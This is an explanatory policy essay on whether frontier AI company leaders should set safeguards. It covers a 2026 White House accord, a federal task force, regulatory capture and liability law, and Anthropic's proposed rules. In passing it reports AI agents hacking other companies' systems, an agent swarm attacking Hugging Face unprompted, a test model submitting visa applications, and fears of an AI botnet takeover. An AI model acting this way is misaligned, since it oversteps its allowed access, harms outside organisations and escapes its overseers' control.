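# Can the leaders of AI companies be trusted to say what safeguards society needs?

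## How governments came to ask AI companies which safeguards are needed

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which safeguards the public needs. Legislators and regulators usually answer that question. A safeguard can be any measure for preventing harm from an AI system, from a filter inside the software to a rule on when a company may release it. The people who run these companies know the systems better than almost anyone outside, but they also earn money by selling them. People have long disputed how far to rely on experts who have a stake in their own advice, and in the United States this dispute now comes with deadlines.

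On 3 December 2026, members of a federal AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. (September reports listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead of SpaceX.) All six had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September on controls for advanced models, and the meeting set deadlines for carrying it out. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also "will aim to have" had an independent committee of its board meet and review its compliance.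 A Semafor report, relayed in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added heft to the Accord but still described it as nonbinding.

The order of the dates is a little odd, because an auditor normally checks a company's practice against an existing standard, and here the companies may hire the auditor a month before they finish the standard. That could be harmless, or even useful if an early auditor tells a company that its draft is too vague to check. The companies also seem to be the ones who write the standards. The White House called them "minimum internal standards", and nothing that CNA quoted from the statement gives a public body any part in drafting or approving them.

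### From a Senate hearing to an accord

Governments have been asking AI companies which safeguards are needed since about May 2023. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate, and Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to say in plain English what rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked who else might do it, Altman offered to send him recommendations. Congress did not create the agency he proposed.

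In July 2023, President Biden's White House took a quicker route and announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the files that contain a trained model from theft, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. Each company could decide for itself how much testing was enough, and the commitments carried no penalty of their own.

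The next step mattered more for the question of who decides. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together, sixteen companies from several continents undertook to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's public policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable, and to refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Home governments might give input on the thresholds "as appropriate". Governments had thus gone beyond asking companies how to make a model safe, and had left it to them to say how much danger was too much. (Whether the companies kept these promises is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

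In June 2026 the US government briefly seemed ready to do more of the checking itself, when President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials could examine frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. The administration presented the order as consistent with its existing stance on regulation. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists earlier moves to remove "onerous regulations" and a December 2025 order against the states' varying AI laws.

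An unsigned blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), gives more detail, though it is a weak source. According to the post, the review would take place in a window of up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency would write classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The post also reports that the White House called off a planned signing on 21 May after David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, warned the president about where voluntary review might lead. If the post is right about the benchmarks, the June order put a public agency in charge of the test for at least one hazard, though no company had to submit its models.

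In Crowell & Moring's judgement, the White House had apparently gone in the other direction by the end of September. Pressure on it had grown in the meantime. Citing Reuters, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) hacked into other companies' systems. Some heads of AI companies had themselves suggested slowing frontier development. The White House meeting on 29 September produced an agreement whose approach the president described as corporate "self-policing".

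Six executives signed it with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign. Trump told attendees that the Accord was "morally binding" and almost like a constitution. The vice president praised working with AI companies in preference to regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) of Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"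 in government usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The task force, named the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, would head it. Crowell & Moring add two more leaders, from the Department of War and the federal personnel office. The force took its first action before it had adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced that action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Two days after her report, the force formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task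 force gets to work*). It also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Unlike the Accord, this was an instruction from the government to the companies.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, after hearing from consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or about eleven days later if they run from the adoption of the charter. The companies' minimum standards are due on 31 January. If everyone keeps to this schedule, the six companies will settle their standards shortly before the government reports on the risks those standards address, and before anyone can take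 account of what the other groups told the force.

### What the Accord contains

The Accord fits on one page. The news agency ANI reproduced most of its text, which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each signatory commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
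2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes whatever goes wrong.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

Boards and auditors do this kind of work in corporate finance. The third layer addresses a real complaint, which is that developers currently do much of their own safety testing. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* put it, the developer can end up as both creator and primary assessor of the technology. Under the Accord, someone other than the developer also examines it.

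It is less clear what the auditors examine. "Operating as intended" leaves open whose intention counts, and since each company designs its own controls, it appears to be the company's. A filter that blocks the ten requests its designers had in mind is operating as intended, so an auditor could certify it in good faith even if it lets an eleventh through. Business Standard notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Instead, the signatories have promised to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices later.

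The Accord also sets no penalty for a company that breaks it and gives no body the job of enforcing it. The task force can call the companies to a meeting, as it did in December, but the Accord gives it no power to impose a penalty if one of them arrives without an auditor. On one point, the Accord is weaker than the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which included a promise to hold back a model that crossed a threshold. The Accord's four layers require companies to fix the problems that the layers reveal, but none sets a condition for releasing a model.

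The Accord's defenders can fairly answer that one page is too short to hold technical standards. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the framework in many ways a positive step. He sees a path towards a standard of self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and police themselves without legal compulsion, but thinks the framework leaves other questions of governance unanswered. The signatories also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law, which Crowell & Moring take as a sign that the signatories do not support doing so now. Some legislators have gone ahead anyway. Illinois requires safety audits by law, California has set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering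 the FRONTIER Act, a bill that shares many of the Accord's principles.

Competitors who agree on common standards at the planned joint meetings may violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Accord's reach is also uncertain, because its text covers companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them, and far more than six companies deploy them.

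### Six steps from a worry to a rule

People who argue about whether company leaders can "specify the protections" often have different tasks in mind: saying what protection society needs, checking that it is in place, or imposing consequences for failure. Specifying protections also involves several decisions that require different kinds of knowledge.

Suppose a rule allows a developer to release a new model to the public only if the model, with its safeguards switched on, succeeds in no more than two out of a hundred attempts to break into a simulated company network. Someone has to decide which releases the rule covers, what the test is, whether the safeguards are on during testing, and how many successful attempts are acceptable.

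| Step | In the invented rule | Under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hazard | Break-ins to other people's networks | The text lists some areas; companies may add more |
| Choosing an acceptable level of risk | Two successes in a hundred, and not zero or ten | No figure and no public decision-maker, so each company |
| Designing controls | Filters, identity checks, monitoring of accounts | Each company |
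| Setting the test | Which network, how many attempts, how skilled a user | The companies, alone or in their joint meetings |
| Verifying | Someone counts the break-ins and inspects the records | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Enforcing | Something happens to a company that releases at five in a hundred | No outside body |

The Accord covers verification in the most detail. It does not address setting the level of risk, the step where the public has the most at stake and a company's engineers appear to have the least special knowledge to offer.

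### Four things that trust can mean

"Trust" can also mean several things. Trusting an adviser may mean believing that the adviser knows the answer (competence), will report it truthfully (honesty), or gains from the same outcome as the person asking (shared interest). Or it may mean believing only that the adviser will face consequences for a bad answer, because someone can find out and act (accountability). We can trust a surgeon's skill while assuming that she cares about her fee, and most of us would accept a fairly greedy accountant if the tax office checked his work.

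If the developer's chief executive proposed the same invented rule, there would be good reason to listen to the part about controls. The company's engineers know which filters users have already bypassed, and an outsider who dictated the design would probably produce something worse. The company also has some interest in making the filters work, since a public failure would embarrass it.

Choosing two rather than zero, however, requires weighing the benefit to everyone who would use the model against the losses of people whose networks it would help to break into, and training large models doesn't teach anyone how to do that. The developer also earns nothing from the model until it is released. Its interest overlaps only partly with the public's. A disaster would hurt the developer too, but a company can lose at most what it is worth, while the harm to other people has no such limit, and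 they had no say in the number.

The choice of test falls somewhere in between, and is perhaps the most awkward of the six. The developer knows better than anyone which simulated networks are hard to break into, so it could pick an unrealistically hard one that its model would fail to breach, and the model would be judged safe. Even if the company accurately reported that the model succeeded twice in a hundred attempts, the result could mislead, because the company could have chosen the network to make the model look safer.

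Accountability can sometimes substitute for other grounds for trust. People accept figures from firms they dislike when an inspector can examine the accounts and a court can punish a false entry. So a company whose character deserves little trust might still be a safe source for test results if someone outside checks them. But an audit can't justify the choice of two as the threshold, because an auditor can confirm that a company met the threshold without judging whether it was right.

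Advice like this carries two risks, conflict of interest and regulatory capture. A conflict of interest is a position in which someone's private gain could bend a judgement they make on others' behalf, whether or not it does. Judges who step aside from cases involving their relatives are not admitting bias, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest whatever their companies have said about safety. Regulatory capture is a later stage, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. It can make rules too weak or too heavy, since a firm with a large compliance department may welcome an expensive requirement that a smaller rival cannot meet. A chief executive's request for strict regulation therefore does not show that the advice is disinterested. Altman's suggestions to the Senate in 2023, for an agency and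 for people to run it, may have been sound and sincere, but they also show how early a regulated company can gain influence over the choice of its regulator.

There are four competing views on who should specify the safeguards. Opponents of new rules think that companies policing themselves, backed by existing law, will do less harm than new rules that the largest firms would end up shaping. Developers think that those who build the systems should propose the requirements and government should make them binding, and the companies' proposals of 30 November 2026 are based on this view. Advocates of public control want government bodies to set the requirements, with the companies as witnesses. Others want specialised private organisations to draft the rules, under a public agency that must approve them and can change them. The Accord as it stands is closest to the view of those who oppose new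 rules, although its sentence about codifying the steps would allow the developers' plan to be adopted later.

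## The case against new rules: self-policing, existing law and the danger of capture

Some opponents of new rules for frontier AI trust developers to manage their own systems, while others distrust developers and fear that any new law would serve the largest companies.

On 29 September, the day he signed the Accord, President Trump was asked why tech leaders should get to regulate themselves. He replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A good argument for self-policing holds even if executives care mainly about their companies, as long as unsafe products are bad for business.

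### What developers know and what they stand to lose

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use to train their models. At a San Francisco conference in September, he argued that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. According to *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the talk, he reasoned that AI is a complicated computing system, but people can control it because they design it. "The market forces are already there," he said, as quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). He advised companies to move as fast as they can and to pause whenever they feel that something is not in control.

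Developers have advantages in policing themselves. A company that finds its model can break out of a test environment can stop the test the same day, while a legislature may need a year to pass a bill and longer to correct a mistake in it. Developers also know that a business that builds a model into its own products will look for another supplier if the model leaks its customers' data. Companies have also paused or delayed work without a new federal law. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks.

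Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, hoped that safeguards would be voluntary and thought that AI companies "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors and the public, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (2026). Self-policing can also include outside checks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that developers should rely on independent experts to check the safety of their models, the Russian business outlet Инк reported.

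But customers mostly punish a company for harm to themselves. The victims of this year's hacking incidents were outside organisations, and an organisation can't protect itself from someone else's AI agent by changing suppliers. Curi (2026) noted in *Scoop* that some of the models involved were unreleased, so following Huang's advice not to release an unsafe product would not have stopped them. Huang later said that AI labs that cannot control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026). This is stricter than anything in the Accord, but without a new law each lab would decide for itself whether it had met that standard.

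Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves or maximise the value of those shares. Huang also has a financial stake, because Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models.

Defenders of self-policing can reply that a company about to sell shares has every reason to avoid a disaster. This is plausible for failures that investors would notice quickly, but less convincing for a risk that a company can run for years without an accident. It also leaves out the company's rivals. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Johnson as saying that developers "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that they should slow down if they want to. But even developers that would prefer a slower pace have good reason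 not to slow down, because pausing alone gives competitors time to catch up and agreeing to pause together may break competition law.

### The race with China

Johnson also cites China as a reason to let the companies set the pace. On 13 September he rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development because China "will overlap us," and proposed that the heads of the AI platforms meet members of Congress to find the right balance, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also described AI as a race with China when he blocked a Democratic safety bill later that month.

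Koonin (2026) makes the argument most carefully, in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He notes that inspectors have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because enrichment plants are large and someone has to mine and process the uranium. Software is much harder to inspect, because anyone can copy a model's files in seconds and a training run looks like weather forecasting from outside a data centre. A government therefore can't easily check whether a rival has kept a promise to hold back, and the rival would gain military and economic power by breaking it. Koonin concludes that limits would restrain the wrong countries, because open societies would comply visibly while closed ones would comply only when it suited them.

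This counts heavily against a moratorium in one country, but much less against an audit or a duty to report incidents. Koonin himself accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, and that oversight at home can make developers more transparent and accountable. His claim about detection also looks weaker for the most advanced models. He gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on rented computers, but the largest developers train on sites that use as much electricity as a city. Those sites are hard to hide, even if an observer can't tell what is running inside.

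The size of the American lead matters for rules that would delay a release. The bill that Cruz blocked, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would have given a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release. Trump says that the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, a 45-day wait would use up little of that lead, especially as developers could run their own tests during the same weeks. If the lead is only two or three months, the wait would use up a large part of it. People who make the China argument tend to contradict themselves by describing the lead as large when they praise American companies and fragile when they oppose a rule.

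China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Those rules deal largely with political content, so they are a poor model for controls on cyberattacks, but a country can evidently require checks before release and remain competitive in AI.

Opponents answer that short delays usually grow longer. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, points out that US regulators can take years to approve a drug or an aircraft. His larger objection is about who would benefit from the delay.

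### Bootleggers, Baptists and the market for regulation

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring and partisan collection of his remarks. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test models before release under government supervision. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for binding federal rules, and Sacks called that regulatory capture as well.

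Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. He told Fox News in September that companies should not come to Washington, create a panic and then request regulations they can meet, as 杨 reported in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度，官员称不会妨碍AI主导地位*, a Chinese-language account of the FTC's plans.

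The theory behind these warnings dates from 1971, when George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that as a rule an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it. Many people had thought that governments imposed regulation on unwilling industries. A government can forbid competitors to enter a market, which no company can do by itself. Politicians supply that protection in return for votes and campaign money from the industry. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

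Stigler argued that the public puts up with this because the gains go to a few and the costs are spread across many. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers a dollar a year and gives five companies $20 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any consumers will spend an afternoon reading it to save a dollar.

Stigler's account leaves open how politicians justify such laws, since they can't easily defend a law by saying that it enriches five companies. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, offered an answer in 1983 with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on religious grounds, and bootleggers profited from it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could quote the Baptists in public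 while the bootleggers quietly supplied money and support.

In the AI version, the Baptists are researchers who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers are large developers who would like fewer rivals. One person can be both. Amodei may believe all his warnings, and Anthropic may still gain from the law he wants, so asking whether he is sincere doesn't help much.

But neither economist showed that a rule with self-interested supporters must be a bad rule. The fact that bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday liquor sales doesn't settle whether the ban is a good one. Industries also don't always get the regulation they want, even in Stigler's own example. Congress opened the airline business to competition in 1978, against the wishes of most large airlines, and later abolished the board.

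Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia and Meta would avoid costs if Congress did nothing. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from start-ups. Aidan Gomez, who called Amodei's proposal for joint safety standards "a cartel by any other name", runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer that those standards might burden. If a stake in the outcome were enough to dismiss someone's advice, we would have to dismiss theirs too.

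Anyone who fears rules written by large companies should also worry about the shared standards that the Accord's signatories plan to write. Sacks nevertheless puts responsibility for safety on the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). This is consistent with his worry about capture, because a company may be a reasonable judge of how to avoid a disaster that would ruin it without being a good judge of what the law should demand of its rivals.

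### One compliance cost and three companies

Sacks's economic case depends on fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. He wrote that Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Suppose a law makes each developer it covers spend $20 million a year on audits, outside evaluators and reports. Three hypothetical companies each make a profit of 20% of sales before this cost. The table shows their annual profits, in millions of dollars, if the law covers everyone and if it covers only companies above a certain size.

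| Developer | Sales | Profit with no law | Law covers everyone | Law covers sales above $50 million | Law covers sales above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 40 | 8 | −12 | 8 | 8 |
| Growing rival | 80 | 16 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| Large developer | 20,000 | 4,000 | 3,980 | 3,980 | 3,980 |

If the law covers everyone, the start-up must spend half of its sales on compliance and the large developer 0.1 per cent. The start-up probably closes, and the large developer may come out ahead. If half of the start-up's customers move to the large developer, it gains $20 million in sales and $4 million in profit. Five such failures would cover its own compliance costs, and ten would leave it $20 million a year better off than with no law. It could therefore support the law purely out of self-interest without lying about safety.

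A threshold of $500 million changes this. The start-up and the growing rival pay nothing and stay in business, so the large developer simply loses $20 million. If it still supports the law, it must have some reason other than driving these rivals out, though it may be hoping to head off something stricter. A threshold of $50 million does much less good. It saves the start-up and sinks the growing rival, and a company with sales of $49 million would have an excellent reason to stop growing. (At $500 million a company would earn $100 million before the cost, so crossing the line would hurt but not kill it.)

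Legislators often set the threshold for regulation by computation instead of sales. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will catch smaller companies over time.

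In the same post, though, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Part of his case against new rules is therefore a case for a better threshold, and legislators can write one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers that meet a computation threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

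Someone who fears capture can still argue that thresholds change after legislators set them, and that large companies will have a lasting reason to lobby for a lower one. Any exemption also faces a safety objection. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter until few protections are left. A high threshold protects competition but also exempts those models.

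### What existing law can do

If Congress passes nothing, courts and existing agencies have to deal with the failures. Trump made this part of his case for self-regulation: "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that."

Three bodies of law matter most. Under negligence law, a victim can recover damages by showing that a developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go forward against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC and state attorneys general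 enforce it.

The ban on deception gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't have, the FTC can take action against it for the false claim. A company that publicly signs the Accord and then breaks its promises may therefore face legal action as well as embarrassment. The drawback is that company lawyers will now prefer promises so vague that the company can't be shown to have broken them.

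Ferguson's FTC is now investigating these matters. News of its inquiry came out one day after the Accord was signed, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's source, and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. 杨 names METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as another target, and reports an FTC official's view that existing law is sufficient.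 At the end of October, Baker Botts still described the testimony as upcoming, and reported that the White House task force was considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies.

Also on 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI faces many other suits. The attorneys general have a fairly ordinary case because it concerns what a company told its customers. A hospital would have a harder case if an AI agent broke into its network.

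Suppose a criminal used the agent. To win in negligence, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would have prevented this use, and that the attack would not have succeeded without the model. This could be hard to prove, because the criminal may have used several tools and deleted the records. Even if the hospital won, the money would arrive years after the patients needed the computers to work. The FTC also acts mostly after the event. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and can only seek an order that carries penalties if the company breaks it later.

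In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell described the conditions under which lawsuits control risk better than safety rules do. Lawsuits work well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, which supports Huang's side. They work badly when a victim can't trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and on financial grounds alone it would refuse to spend $2 million a year to remove the risk.

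A developer worth $100 billion would have the right incentive in this example. The threat of damages therefore works better on large companies than on small ones, which are the companies Sacks wants to spare from new rules. Accepting both the capture argument and the liability argument means having the least control over start-ups that could do a great deal of harm.

Existing law does include a few powers that officials can use before anyone suffers harm. In June, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that when officials stretch laws written for other purposes, they build up "regulatory debt", quick fixes that make each later problem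 harder to solve. This approach also fits poorly with the wish to keep government out of the way, since a company can plan for a published rule more easily than for an informal demand from officials.

Some Republicans want more than existing law. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri supports mandatory testing before deployment and plans a bill on AI companies' liability. Supporters of liability would make developers carry insurance to cover damages they couldn't pay themselves. Insurers, with their own money at risk, would charge careless developers more. But a legislature would have to pass a law requiring the insurance, and someone would have to decide how large a disaster the policy must cover.

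## The developers' case for proposing rules that government makes binding

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two rival frontier developers asked, within hours of each other, for limits on what their own companies may build. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements and listed what Anthropic already does without one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a shorter memo by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all frontier developers would share. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," as quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

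Other industry leaders want governments involved but have offered less detail. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". In the remarks that VandeHei and Allen report, neither Hassabis nor Suleyman named a body to write the rules or a penalty for breaking them.

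### Why a company would ask for a law

Amodei starts from the claim that the danger of AI is not a fixed probability. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installed and how the developer tested them. Developers also see new dangers first, because they have the most capable models before anyone can buy them. For example, on the day Amodei's essay came out, outsiders learned from Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical.

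In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also explained why he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

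Developers say they want binding rules, rather than slowing down voluntarily, because a company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors. Suppose two equal developers are each about to release a model, and three more months of safety work would cost each of them $2 million. If both did the work, each could expect to save $8 million in losses from accidents, leaving it $6 million better off than if both rushed. If only one did it, that company would lose $20 million in sales to the other, and each would save only $4 million, because the rushed model could still cause an accident that scares customers away from both. The careful company would end up $18 million worse off than if both had rushed, and its rival $24 million better off. Each company therefore earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, but a law that made both wait would leave each $6 million better off than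 if both rushed.

OpenAI makes the same point in its memo, without the calculation. It asks for shared standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind, and complains that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable rules.

Amodei has also long relied on setting an example, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for more powerful systems as well as a race for safety. Amodei can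 concede much of this and still want a law, because a single company that ignores good examples can put the public at risk, even if they persuade most of the industry.

### Amodei's five principles

The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. They would first have to assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, says the assessment would cover alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), monitoring and security. Earlier proposals dealt mainly with models on sale, but a model used only inside the company can also go wrong or be stolen. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.

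The company writes the assessment, and this requirement alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop the training. Mowshowitz welcomes independent audits of these reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy.

Testing and auditing would have more force. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also check how well a company protects its model's files from theft, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile and partisan commentary but one that lists the provisions in detail. The government could then block a release, or even a training run inside the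 company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants it to follow a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the Accord leaves to each company.

Every frontier developer would also have to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. They could work for the government or for licensed private organisations, and Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. In September he described their role as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, so the power to block would stay with the government.

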